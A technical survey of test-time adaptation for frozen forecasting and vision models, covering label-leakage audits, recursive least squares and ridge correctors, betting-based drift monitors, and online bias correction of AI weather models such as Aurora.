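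With 96 input values and 720 forecast steps, there are 49 input frequencies and 361 forecast frequencies, or 410 in total. FAC uses four real numbers per frequency for each of seven variables, plus 14 gates, which gives 11,494 parameters. PETSA has 110,174 and TAFAS about 3.7 million. Despite having fewer parameters, FAC is not always faster, because the Fourier transforms take time.

Under the strict protocol, all three adapters usually improved on the frozen forecasters, and FAC was often the best. On ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes, the error of iTransformer's 96-step forecasts was 0.382 when frozen, 0.368 with TAFAS and 0.346 with FAC. But with PatchTST on ETTh1 at 720 steps, FAC reduced the error only from 0.711 to 0.710, while TAFAS reduced it to 0.681.

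### An audit with delayed labels

In *Training on the Future* (October 2026), Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini varied the delay d, where the outcome of a forecast issued at step s becomes available for learning at step s + d. All forecasts cover H = 24 steps, so d = 24 is the shortest delay possible in real use. They also tried d = 48 and d = 96, because meter readings and data checks can delay labels further. Setting d = 1 reproduces the leaky test.

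They ran the released code of TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA on PatchTST, trained with the recipe supplied with that code. Small changes to the code delayed each method's updates and shortened its partial labels to match the delay. The audit covers five datasets: ETTm1 and ETTh2 with seven variables each, weather with 21, electricity use with 321 and road traffic with 862. They used the first 25% of each series for training, 5% for validation and the remaining 70% for testing. A difference counted as significant if its 95% interval, computed by resampling blocks of consecutive steps, excluded zero.

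At d = 24 the patches change nothing, and Fentazi and colleagues describe COSA's protocol as free of leakage, whereas Haochun Wang and colleagues were concerned that it leaks. Neither group tested COSA on 720-step exchange-rate forecasts, where its gain was most surprising. Haochun Wang and colleagues left that case out because no batch matures before their test data end. If Im and Kwon divided the data in the same way, learning from matured batches can hardly explain the 61% reduction they reported for that case.

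### Recursive least squares

As a reference, Fentazi and colleagues built a closed-form corrector, which an exact formula fits without gradient steps. For every variable and every step ahead, it multiplies four inputs by four weights w:

- the frozen forecast;
- the constant 1;
- the last observed value, minus the mean of the past day;
- the value one season (usually a day) earlier, minus the same mean.

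The weights start at (1, 0, 0, 0), which reproduces the frozen forecast. When an outcome y arrives for the inputs x, recursive least squares updates the weights in three steps:

g = P x / (λ + xᵀ P x)

w ← w + g (y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀ P) / λ

The matrix P measures how uncertain the weights still are, and the gain g determines how far each weight moves. The forgetting factor λ, at most 1, makes old data count for less.

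With a single input x = 1, P = 10, λ = 0.99, w = 0 and an outcome of 2, the gain is 10 / 10.99 = 0.91. The weight becomes 0.91 × 2 = 1.82, and P falls to 0.91. If the next outcome is 3, the gain is 0.91 / 1.90 = 0.48, and the weight moves to about 2.39. If the input stays at 1, P settles at 0.01, and each new outcome then moves the weight by 1% of the error. With λ = 1, the gain keeps shrinking towards zero.

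Forgetting can also make the method unstable. If an input stays at zero for a while, its gain is zero, but the third formula still divides P by 0.99 at each step. After 500 steps P is about 150 times as large, and the first nonzero input causes a huge change in the weights. Fentazi and colleagues therefore cap the average of P's diagonal entries at 10. On the electricity data with DLinear, a single filter had an error of about 53 million without the cap and 5.96 with it.

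### Why a median

The best λ differs between datasets and delays, so the corrector runs six filters with λ values from 0.99 to 1. For each variable and step, it outputs the median of the six corrected forecasts and the frozen model's forecast. If six of these seven values lie between 20 and 22 and the other is 4,000, the median still lies between 20 and 22. On the electricity data, two of the six filters had errors in the thousands even with the cap, but the median forecast's error was 6.04.

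Choosing the filter with the lowest past error is unreliable because labels arrive late. A filter that starts to fail at step 100 stays in use until the true values for its bad forecasts arrive, up to d steps later. With DLinear as the forecaster, this rule had an error of 2.75 on ETTh2, compared with 1.17 for the median and 1.29 for the frozen model. On weather, its error was 10.52, compared with 0.80 and 1.41. The rule beat the median by 10% on electricity because the filter that forgets fastest was the best there throughout.

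Weights based on past errors may work better when feedback arrives sooner. In *Learning from Yesterday's Error*, Huang, Yuan and Yang (2026) correct short-term forecasts of demand for bicycles and taxis. Adding the previous day's error to the forecast did worse than no correction, because one day's error is mostly noise. Averaging errors over many days at several smoothing rates, and giving more weight to the rates that had done well, improved accuracy on all seven datasets.

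### Results of the audit

The table shows squared errors at d = 24. The ELF-style corrector, Fentazi and colleagues' own version of ELF, averages a linear forecast with the frozen model's forecast. It was too slow for the two widest datasets.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 71.8 | 2.57 |
| Repeat the last season | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 6.46 | 0.78 |
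| Frozen PatchTST | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.655 | 4.76 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.656 | 4.81 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.787 | 6.62 | 0.460 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.648 | 5.52 | 0.412 |
| DynaTTA | 0.62 | 1.49 | 0.697 | 5.46 | not run |
| Least-squares bank | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.624 | 4.76 | 0.410 |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

All four published adapters lowered the error on ETTm1, though PETSA's improvement was significant in only one of three training runs. DynaTTA beat the least-squares bank by 7% at the shortest delay, but each of its updates takes about 2,500 times as long. At the longer delays, the two performed about equally well. The ELF-style corrector beat all four adapters at every delay.

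The frozen model was unusually weak on ETTm1, where repeating the last day's values gave a much lower error. An online linear forecaster that did not use PatchTST had the lowest error, 0.51. Much of the gain on this dataset therefore probably comes from replacing a poor forecast rather than from tracking a shift.

On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain of any published adapter over its frozen model was 0.5%, by TAFAS on traffic. At longer delays, TAFAS was slightly worse than the frozen model on traffic. All four adapters significantly increased the error on electricity, PETSA by 39%. On weather, PETSA was 20% worse than the frozen model and DynaTTA was 6% worse. On ETTh2, no method was significantly better than repeating the last value, and with a delay of 96 steps, COSA's error was 0.72 to 0.80 above the frozen model's.

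Fentazi and colleagues measured leakage with simple adapters of their own. One, a form of intercept correction, adds a running average of recent errors to the next forecast. Its error on ETTh2 was 0.63 with leaky labels and 1.32 with properly delayed ones, an increase of 110%. Repeating the last value gives an error of 1.12, so the adapter's error was lower than this baseline only with leaky labels. Leakage had a much smaller effect on the least-squares bank on ETTm1, at 6% to 8%. They did not run the four published methods with leaky labels, so the 110% applies only to the simple adapter.

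On ETTm1 with correct labels, the same running average raised the frozen model's error from 1.52 to 2.84 at a delay of 24 steps, but lowered it to 1.28 at 96 steps. The data are recorded every 15 minutes, so 24 steps are six hours and 96 steps are one day. The average probably applied the morning's errors to the afternoon at the shorter delay, and errors from the same time of day at the longer one.

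### Where the least-squares bank fails

Taking the median protects the bank's forecast against a few bad filters, but not when most of them are bad. Six of the seven forecasts come from adapting filters, so they largely determine the median even when the frozen model's forecast is the best. On ETTh2, the bank's error was 0.16 to 0.26 above the frozen model's at a delay of 48 steps and 0.33 to 0.44 above it at 96. Fentazi and colleagues call the bank statistically level with the frozen model at the shortest delay, but their intervals show it was significantly worse in one of the three training runs.

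The ELF-style corrector avoided this harm. It weights its two forecasts by their recent errors, and at a delay of 96 steps it did about as well as the frozen model. It was also more accurate than the bank on ETTm1 and ETTh2. The bank's remaining advantages are its speed (0.056 milliseconds per step, against about 7 for the corrector) and its ability to handle hundreds of variables.

### The case for the adapters

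The audit tested each adapter under narrow conditions. It forecast only 24 steps ahead, whereas the published gains were often largest at 720, and PatchTST was the only deep forecaster in its main comparison. The training period was also short. With the more usual split of 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, Haochun Wang and colleagues found that TAFAS and PETSA usually helped, even when they used only matured labels.

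COSA's error also depends on its settings. Fentazi and colleagues used the default settings in the COSA code for their main results. With the settings in the released scripts, COSA's error on ETTh2 in one training run fell from 1.53 to 1.24, level with the frozen model's. On ETTm1, the same change raised COSA's error from 1.03 to 1.18. A user would have to know in advance which settings suit the data.

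The training recipe affected error more than any adapter did. On electricity, the frozen PatchTST had an error of 119.6 with the auditors' recipe and 4.76 with the COSA code's recipe. Adaptation can also change which forecaster is best. On ETTm1 with the auditors' recipe, PatchTST beat DLinear when both were frozen (1.14 against 1.53), but DLinear was better when both used the bank (0.56 against 0.64).

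### Ridge regression on a few cosine curves

Fujimoto and Nishi tested more forecasters under the same minimum delay in *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction* (October 2026). Their corrector, DRiC, describes each block of 24 values by eight numbers, the strengths of its eight slowest cosine components. A ridge regression predicts these eight numbers for the next forecast error. Its 18 inputs are the eight numbers for the frozen forecast, the eight for the latest 24 observations, the last observed value and a constant.

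As in ELF, two running sums determine the weights, but DRiC also lets old data fade. For inputs φ and an observed error z:

G ← ρG + φφᵀ + (1 − ρ)κI

R ← ρR + φzᵀ

weights = G⁻¹R

With ρ ≈ 0.995, a block's influence halves after 128 further blocks, and κ is the ridge penalty. The last term in the first formula prevents the instability of plain recursive least squares. When an input stays at zero, its entry in G settles at κ instead of decaying to zero, so the weights remain bounded.

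DRiC then multiplies the correction by a blending weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the last 32 blocks. If the corrections were +2 and the frozen model's errors turned out to be +1, the weight is 0.5. If the corrections had the wrong sign, it is 0. DRiC also skips learning from any block whose error is far above the usual level. In the standard weather file, 81 missing readings appear as −9999. DRiC's error on that file was 7.9% lower than the frozen model's with this safeguard, and eight times the frozen model's without it. The least-squares bank raised the error on the same file by 78%.

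For the main comparison, Fujimoto and Nishi filled in the missing readings. They used seven datasets and three forecasters, each trained with three random seeds on two lengths of history, for a total of 126 cases. The gradient-trained adapters used learning rates chosen on earlier data. The table shows the average percentage reduction in squared error relative to the frozen model.

| Method | All 126 cases | Electricity | Traffic |
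|---|---|---|---|
| COSA | 5.9 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| TAFAS | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| PETSA | 7.6 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| FAC | 8.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Least-squares bank | 8.8 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| ELF | 13.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| DRiC | 14.6 | 14.4 | 13.0 |

DRiC was more accurate than ELF in 99 of the 126 cases but less accurate on traffic. DRiC also stores 15 to 17 times less data between forecasts. The four ETT datasets make up 72 of the cases, so the overall average is weighted towards them.

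The gradient-trained adapters helped on electricity here, whereas every one that Fentazi and colleagues tested made forecasts worse. One likely reason is that Fujimoto and Nishi applied the blending weight to every method, so a correction that had recently increased the error shrank towards zero. They also trained the forecasters on half of each series instead of a quarter. All their forecasts cover 24 steps. They did not test a version of DRiC that was fitted once before use and then left unchanged, so it is unclear how much of its gain depends on learning during use.

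## 2026: Whether an adapting model can monitor itself

DRiC shrinks a correction that has recently made forecasts worse. It can do this because the true values eventually arrive. A roadside camera's operator never receives the true labels, so a classifier that has adapted badly can keep misclassifying lorries without anyone noticing. Its confidence doesn't reveal the failure, because a collapsed classifier is very confident. SAR resets the model when the average entropy becomes abnormally small, and the weighted flips method estimates accuracy from the predictions that change during adaptation, but neither method has a known false alarm rate.

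### Betting that nothing has changed

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, proposed POEM, which builds on a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Before use, POEM runs the source model on held-back, unlabelled source images and records the prediction entropies. During use, it converts the entropy of each new image into a number u, the share of the recorded entropies that do not exceed it. If the new images come from the same distribution as the source images, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Foggy images usually have higher entropies, which push u above 0.5.

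The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of play money and bets on each image before it arrives. The gambler's wealth S then changes as follows:

S ← S · (1 + ε (u − 0.5))

The bet ε lies between −2 and 2, and a positive ε increases the wealth when u is above 0.5. With ε = 1, u = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and u = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1 for any ε, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. If every image gave u = 0.8, a bet of 1 would multiply the wealth by 1.3 each time, and the wealth would pass 100 after 18 images. POEM learns ε from the earlier results.

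Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how often a gambler in a fair game gets rich:

P(S ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.01, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The game is fair, so if gamblers stop on reaching 100, their average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 1% of them stopped with 100, their money alone would lift the average above 1. The limit covers the whole run, however long, so the operator can check after every image. Repeating an ordinary 1% significance test after every image would almost certainly give a false alarm eventually.

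POEM also uses the bet to adapt the model. It replaces u with Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u and takes the source entropy at that rank as the target. With ε = 1, u = 0.9 becomes 0.855, so the target is slightly lower than the image's current entropy. A gradient step on γ and β moves the entropy towards the target. If ε = 0, then Q(u) = u and the model does not change. If the entropies have become too low, ε turns negative and the update raises them, which entropy minimisation never does.

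On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images processed one at a time, a vision transformer was 51.7% accurate when frozen, 62.2% with Tent, 64.1% with EATA and 67.4% with POEM. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, POEM and EATA were nearly equal, at 38.9% and 38.6%. On clean images, ε stayed near zero and POEM barely changed the transformer. In a test on slightly brightened images, the wealth grew to as much as 10²⁰⁰ for a frozen ResNet-50 but levelled off when the model adapted.

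Bar and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that adaptation has worked. However, POEM trains the model to produce entropies like those of the source data, so the wealth could also level off while the model was misclassifying images with ordinary confidence. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the class mix could cause needless adaptation. The game is also fair only if earlier images do not help to predict the next u. If lorries usually have low entropies, a gambler can profit from a long run of lorries even when the images themselves have not shifted.

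### A forecast adapter and its monitor

Forecast errors depend on one another even more strongly than neighbouring video frames do. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a monitor that uses the same errors as the adapter it monitors. They adapted 96-step forecasts from three frozen foundation models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) on five data streams (ETTh2, ETTm1, weather, electricity and traffic).

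Their adapter multiplies each forecast value f by a slope and adds an intercept, with a separate pair for each of the 96 steps. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that drift, updates each pair. It works like recursive least squares, except in how it computes P and the gain g for the input x = (f, 1):

P ← P/λ + Q

S = xᵀ P x + R

g = P x / S

Q is how much the slope and intercept may drift between updates, R is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, and S is the expected squared error. The adapter learns λ, Q and R during use. If only the intercept is uncertain, with P = 1 and R = 3 at the second line, then S = 4 and the gain is 0.25, so an error of 2 moves the intercept by 0.5.

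For each forecast, the monitor divides the squared errors by S and adds them up over the 96 steps to get a score. It then computes p, the share of the last 250 scores that are higher than the new one, breaking ties at random, so an unusually large error gives a small p. The monitor multiplies its wealth by κp^(κ−1) after each forecast. With κ = 0.5, this factor is 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.56 for p = 0.81. The monitor averages the wealth over 19 values of κ and raises an alarm when the average reaches 20, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

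Here the game is fair if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank. The monitor resets its wealth after an alarm and forgets old scores, and Ville's inequality covers neither change. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the textbook test, which keeps every score and never resets.

### Why overlapping forecasts break the guarantee

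Suppose a model issues a 4-step forecast every hour. The forecast from hour 100 covers hours 101 to 104, and the next covers hours 102 to 105, so their outcomes share three of four values. Even if the forecasts are perfect except for random noise, the scores are related. Let ξ be the scaled squared noise in each hour, independent between hours and with variance v. Each score is the sum of four values of ξ and has variance 4v. Scores k hours apart share 4 − k of those values, so their covariance is (4 − k)v and their correlation is (4 − k)/4:

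| Hours between forecasts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation of the scores | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the squared errors are 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 and each score sums four consecutive errors, the scores are 4, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 4. One unusual hour produces four high scores. If each high score has p = 0.01, the wealth at κ = 0.5 grows by a factor of 5⁴ = 625, although a single event should multiply it only by 5. With a 96-step forecast, each outcome affects 96 consecutive scores.

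Han and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data in which nothing changed. The scorer knew the true noise level and did no learning. When every forecast had fresh, independent noise, the textbook test raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the random tie-breaking, in line with the expected maximum of 3. When overlapping forecasts shared their outcomes, as they do in practice, it raised an alarm in 58 or 59 runs. With the adapter learning, it raised an alarm in 1 or 2 runs with independent noise and 54 or 55 with shared outcomes.

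A monitor can also raise false alarms while the adapter is still settling. In another simulation in which no change occurred, the adapter's estimate of R was still converging when monitoring began after 500 steps. The average score rose slowly from 90 to 96, so new scores kept ranking above most earlier ones, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. When monitoring began after 2,000 steps instead, it raised none.

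On the real streams, the textbook test raised alarms in all 180 runs that used the adapter's scores. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the data, but the test also raised alarms in 39 to 45 of 45 runs that used the errors of frozen models, depending on how the errors were scaled. A model that underestimates demand in one hour tends to do so in the next, so the test's guarantee can fail even without adaptation.

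### A change that the adapter hides

To test for missed alarms, Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the data. The adapter corrected for it within 96 steps and its scores returned to normal, while the frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps. The researchers then ran an e-detector, a relative of the betting test that looks for the start of a change. Within 960 steps, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs using the frozen model's errors and in none using the adapter's. It raised no alarms on the unchanged data.

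An alarm based on the frozen model's errors means that the data have changed, which may call for retraining, but it does not mean that adaptation is making the errors worse. After the change, the adapter's error was 0.16 to 0.73 times the frozen model's on four of the streams, but 2 to 323 times the frozen model's on weather.

### Damage from the response

After an alarm, the monitor makes the adapter learn faster for 50 steps. It multiplies P by four, raises Q tenfold and sets λ to 0.95. In the example with P = 1 and R = 3, multiplying P by four raises the gain from 0.25 to 4/7, or about 0.57, so an error of 2 moves the intercept by 1.14 instead of 0.5. If a brief disturbance caused the error, the adapter adjusts the model to fit that disturbance.

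The weather stream contains such an event, three steps long. The table shows squared errors on that stream with realistically delayed labels. Results that varied between runs are averaged over 20 runs. The cutoff limits the effect of large errors and skips the largest, without using a betting test.

| Method | TiRex | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
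| Adapter, no monitor | 0.29 | 5.75 | 0.52 |
| Adapter, monitor with full response | 0.52 | 8.74 | 1.63 |
| Same, without multiplying P | 0.32 | 2.33 | 0.32 |
| Adapter, fixed cutoff | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.128 |

The cutoff did best of the adapted versions here, but it treated 34% of ordinary steps as outliers instead of the intended 0.1%. It also did badly when the researchers gave the adapter labels with a lasting error.

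### Whether the adapter was worth protecting

When the adapter learned from labels that would not yet exist in real use, it beat the frozen model on 12 of 15 combinations of model and stream. Han and colleagues then tried two realistic protocols. When the adapter learned from each true value as it arrived, it did worse than the frozen model on 14 of 15 combinations, with a median error 34% higher. When it waited for complete outcomes, it did worse on all 15, with a median error 60% higher.

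These losses do not occur with every adapter. Fixing λ at 0.999, so that the filter discounted old data more slowly, cut the median loss with complete outcomes from 60% to 5%. ORCA, which predicts the frozen model's error from its input and forecast, improved on the frozen model in all 12 combinations outside weather and lowered the median error over all 15 by 14%. But ORCA's scores also set off the textbook test in all 45 runs, so the test did not distinguish a helpful adapter from a harmful one.

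### Comparing with the frozen model directly

The most direct safeguard is to run the frozen model in parallel and compare errors. Methods that adjust only the output already have the frozen forecast, while methods that change the network's layers need a second forward pass. Han and colleagues combined the adapted and frozen forecasts with weights that depend exponentially on past errors, much as ELF does. With complete, delayed outcomes, the mixture's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's and at worst 17.7% above it. After the artificial change, the mixture kept most of the adapter's gains on the other streams and was at most 18% worse than the frozen model on weather. The comparison assumes that the outcomes are correct. When the researchers added a lasting offset to the labels, the weights favored forecasts closer to the false labels, and the mixture did much worse than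 the frozen model.

Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap. In the simulation without learning, this restores the guarantee because the noise in separate periods is independent. Real errors can still be related across periods, and a learning adapter carries information from one period to the next. On the real streams, spacing the scores cut the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, mostly because the monitor had only 1/96 as many chances to raise one. Hourly data then provide one score every four days, or about 90 a year, so detection is slow. The adapter should still learn from every forecast, because its errors grew out of control on 3 of the 15 combinations when it learned only from every 96th.

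### Uncertainty about the adapted parameters

Classifiers without labels have no errors to compare. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, instead treat the adapted parameters θ as uncertain quantities that drift over time. For each batch, their framework works as follows:

1. It widens the current distribution of θ to allow for drift.
2. It multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−β · loss), where the loss is usually the prediction entropy and β sets how much weight the new batch gets.
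3. It averages the predictions over the resulting distribution.

Suppose one parameter has mean 0 and variance 0.25 after the widening, and the new batch's loss is ½(θ − 1)². With β = 4, the mean moves to 0.5 and the variance falls to 0.125. With β = 1, the mean and variance both become 0.2. Tent corresponds to a version with no uncertainty in θ. If two equally likely values of θ give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35 for "lorry", the average is 0.65, and the operator can see that the answer depends on the adaptation.

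The framework assumes that a lower loss means better parameters. If a collapsed classifier has lower entropy, the distribution can narrow around it, giving high confidence to the wrong parameters. Corrales and Ríos Insua acknowledge that instability and forgetting remain possible. If the starting distribution is set around the source parameters and is narrower for those that matter more on source data, its effect is similar to that of EATA's penalty.

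### A few true labels

A small number of labels can reveal harm that entropy cannot, and Han and colleagues list monitors that use such labels to bound a deployed model's running error. In a simple betting test, someone labels randomly chosen camera images, and an imaginary gambler with a starting wealth of 1 bets on each image that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 if the frozen model is right and halves if the adapted one is. While the adapted model is at least as accurate, the gambler makes no money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% if the alarm is set to go off at a wealth of 20. If the frozen model is right on 80% of the images bet on, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 bets. The labelled images must be a random sample of what the camera records. If people label only the pictures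 they can easily make out, the test can miss a model that fails in fog.

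## 2026: Correcting an AI weather model as the climate changes

Decades before neural networks could forecast the weather, forecasters were using observations that arrived after each forecast to correct weather models' output without changing the models themselves. A numerical weather model simulates the atmosphere on a grid, and the temperature it gives for a grid cell often differs systematically from the reading at a station in that cell, for example because the model smooths out hills. A regression can learn this difference.

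### Model output statistics and running corrections

According to Dallavalle (2020), the first such regression product for the whole contiguous United States appeared in January 1972. It forecast the chance of rain and replaced a product that forecasters had made by judgement. The method is called model output statistics (MOS). Kalnay, in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, describes it as a least-squares fit of station observations to 10 to 20 predictors, mostly variables that the weather model forecasts.

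Suppose a model forecasts 10, 14 and 18 degrees on three days, and the station records 8, 13 and 18. A regression fitted to these days multiplies each forecast by 1.25 and subtracts 4.5, so a later forecast of 12 becomes 10.5. If an upgrade then removes the error and the model correctly forecasts 8 degrees, the old regression still changes this to 5.5. MOS therefore needs several years of forecasts from an unchanged model, while forecasting centres want to improve their models often.

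Adaptive regression avoids the long wait by updating the coefficients after every observation with a Kalman filter, much like the forecast adapter that Han and colleagues monitored. Kalnay compares the methods on 24-hour temperature forecasts for eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw model's typical error was 5.36 K. Adaptive regression, with the model's own temperature as its only predictor, cut this to 3.07 K after a few days of learning. MOS, with more than ten predictors and several years of training data, cut it to 2.29 K.

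In 2006, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) adopted an even simpler method, a form of intercept correction called the decaying average. It keeps one number d per location and forecast length, subtracts it from each forecast, and updates it when the observation arrives:

d ← (1 − α) d + α (forecast − observation)

The weight α determines how quickly old errors lose influence on the correction. If updates come every Δt days and an error's influence should halve every H days, then α = 1 − 2^(−Δt/H). Daily updates and a half-life of 30 days give α = 1 − 2^(−1/30) ≈ 0.023. With this weight, if the model suddenly becomes 2 K too warm, d rises to 1 K after 30 days and 1.5 K after 60. NCEP's weight of 0.02 has a half-life of about 34 days.

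Glahn's *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts* tested weights from 0.025 to 0.1 at 1,319 US stations. All reduced the average bias, but only 0.025 and 0.05 consistently reduced the absolute error. With a weight of 0.1, the correction for one Minnesota town reached 2.5 °F in October 2011, after the run of low forecasts that caused it had ended.

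### Reanalysis and forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

Every weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines observations with a recent short forecast. A reanalysis produces these estimates for past decades using one fixed version of the weather model, so that software upgrades do not cause jumps in the record. ERA5, the reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), begins in 1940. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) calls ERA5 a key training dataset for AI weather models. These models typically learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere, often six hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next.

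A weather model trained on past decades can make forecasts that are too cold as the climate warms. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) examined FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecasts of winter land temperatures from December 2020 to February 2025. The models' training data end in 2015 and 2017, respectively. Two days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.35 K colder than the ERA5 reanalysis, and Pangu-Weather's were 0.26 K colder. The forecasts most resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

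Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. The training data contain two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's hot ones. Part of the bias may come from a mismatch between datasets, because the forecasts started from American analyses instead of ERA5.

Giving a model greenhouse gas levels does not remove the lag. ACE2, a climate model that takes the carbon dioxide level as an input, was also 0.35 K too cold in years it had not trained on. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, attributes such failures to models learning correlations that are then assumed to persist.

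### Two corrections around a frozen Aurora

In November 2026, *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, combined a running bias correction with a small trainable correction inside a neural network. The network is Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model introduced in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024). Xiong and colleagues trained their own copy on ERA5 data from 1959 to 1968, on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, and then froze its weights. It predicts 69 fields: five variables at each of 13 pressure levels and four at the surface.

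The method treats the forecast error as the sum of two parts. A persistent error stays in one place, such as when a model is too cold over the same mountains every morning. A flow-dependent error changes with the weather, such as when the model wrongly predicts the air currents around a typhoon.

For the flow-dependent part, they look for the directions in the network's decoder to which the forecast error is most sensitive. The decoder turns internal features back into weather maps. The preparation uses only the first ten years:

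1. Run every eighth example through the frozen model, and compute the gradient G of the loss for each weight matrix W in the last two decoder stages and the output layers.
2. Add up G Gᵀ and Gᵀ G over the examples. The leading eigenvectors of the two sums are the output and input directions with the largest gradients. (The sums are too large to store, so the method estimates the eigenvectors from random projections.)
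3. Keep 128 directions of each kind as the columns of U and V.

In the later decoder stage, 32 input directions captured more than 90% of the total squared gradient in the median layer. The gradient was less concentrated on the output side, where 128 directions captured only about 55% in the earlier stage.

During use, a layer with input h computes:

W h + U A Vᵀ h

U, V and W stay fixed, and the method learns only A, a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per layer. The correction still varies with the weather because it depends on h. For example, suppose U and V each have a single direction, with V = (0.6, 0.8) and A = 0.1. Then h = (1, 2) gives a correction of 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 along U, and h = (2, −1) gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

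The persistent part is a map b for each variable, with one value per grid point. Separate maps cover forecasts that start at midnight and at noon, Greenwich time. A gate q between 0 and 1, one per variable and start time, controls how much of the map to add:

final forecast = frozen forecast + flow-dependent correction + q · b

When the true state arrives, the method takes one gradient step on A, uses the decaying average above to move b towards the error left after the flow-dependent correction, and updates the gate.

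The default half-life of the map is 7 days, which gives α ≈ 0.094 for daily updates. A half-life of 30 days raised the average error by 0.6%, and a half-life of one day raised it by 0.9%. The best weight is close to the 0.1 that Glahn found too high for forecasts more than six days ahead. A six-hour forecast has much less random error, so its recent errors are probably a clearer sign of bias.

### The gate and its regret bound

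The gate compares two forecasts, one with only the flow-dependent correction and one with the full map added. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be their squared errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then:

q ← q exp(−η ℓ₂) / [(1 − q) exp(−η ℓ₁) + q exp(−η ℓ₂)]

The gate starts at 0.5. With η = 1, ℓ₁ = 0.3 and ℓ₂ = 0.1, it rises to 0.55 after one forecast and to 0.88 after ten with the same values. ELF uses the same kind of rule to weight its two forecasters.

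Regret is the total loss of the gate's weighted choice minus the total loss of whichever fixed option turns out to be better. After T forecasts, it is at most:

log 2 / η + η T / 8

In the proof, each option has the weight ½ exp(−η × its total loss so far), and Z is the sum of the two weights. Each forecast adds at most −η m + η²/8 to log Z, where m is the gate's weighted loss on that forecast. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which applies because the losses lie between 0 and 1. Z is also at least the weight of the better option. Combining these two facts and dividing by η gives the bound.

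The bound is smallest at η = √(8 log 2 / T). For T = 1,000, this gives η ≈ 0.074 and a regret of at most 18.6, or about 0.019 per forecast. Xiong and colleagues use η = 1, which did best in their tests, but the bound is then 125.7, or 0.126 per forecast, a weak guarantee when the worst possible loss is 1.

Both options also include the flow-dependent correction, so the bound would hold even if that correction made every forecast worse than the frozen model's. Raising the learning rate for A from 0.002 to 0.005 more than doubled the average squared error, so this risk is real. A mixture that includes the frozen forecast, like the one Han and colleagues tried, would guard against it.

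### Results from 1969 to 2022

The test ran in time order from 1969 to 2022, with about 39,400 forecasts. Each update came only after the six-hour outcome was known, which avoids leakage. Across all 69 fields and forecasts of 6 to 72 hours, squared error was 4.17% lower and absolute error 2.76% lower than with the delta-Adapter, the strongest of six baselines.

The table shows squared errors for six-hour forecasts. Z500 is the height of the surface where the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. The running bias correction is a decaying average applied only to the frozen forecast.

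| Field | Frozen model | delta-Adapter | Running bias correction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | 1,410 | 676 | 623 | 582 |
| Temperature at 2 metres | 0.327 | 0.310 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| Sea-level pressure | 1,203 | 1,089 | 1,016 | 977 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| East–west wind at 850 hPa | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.366 | 0.354 |

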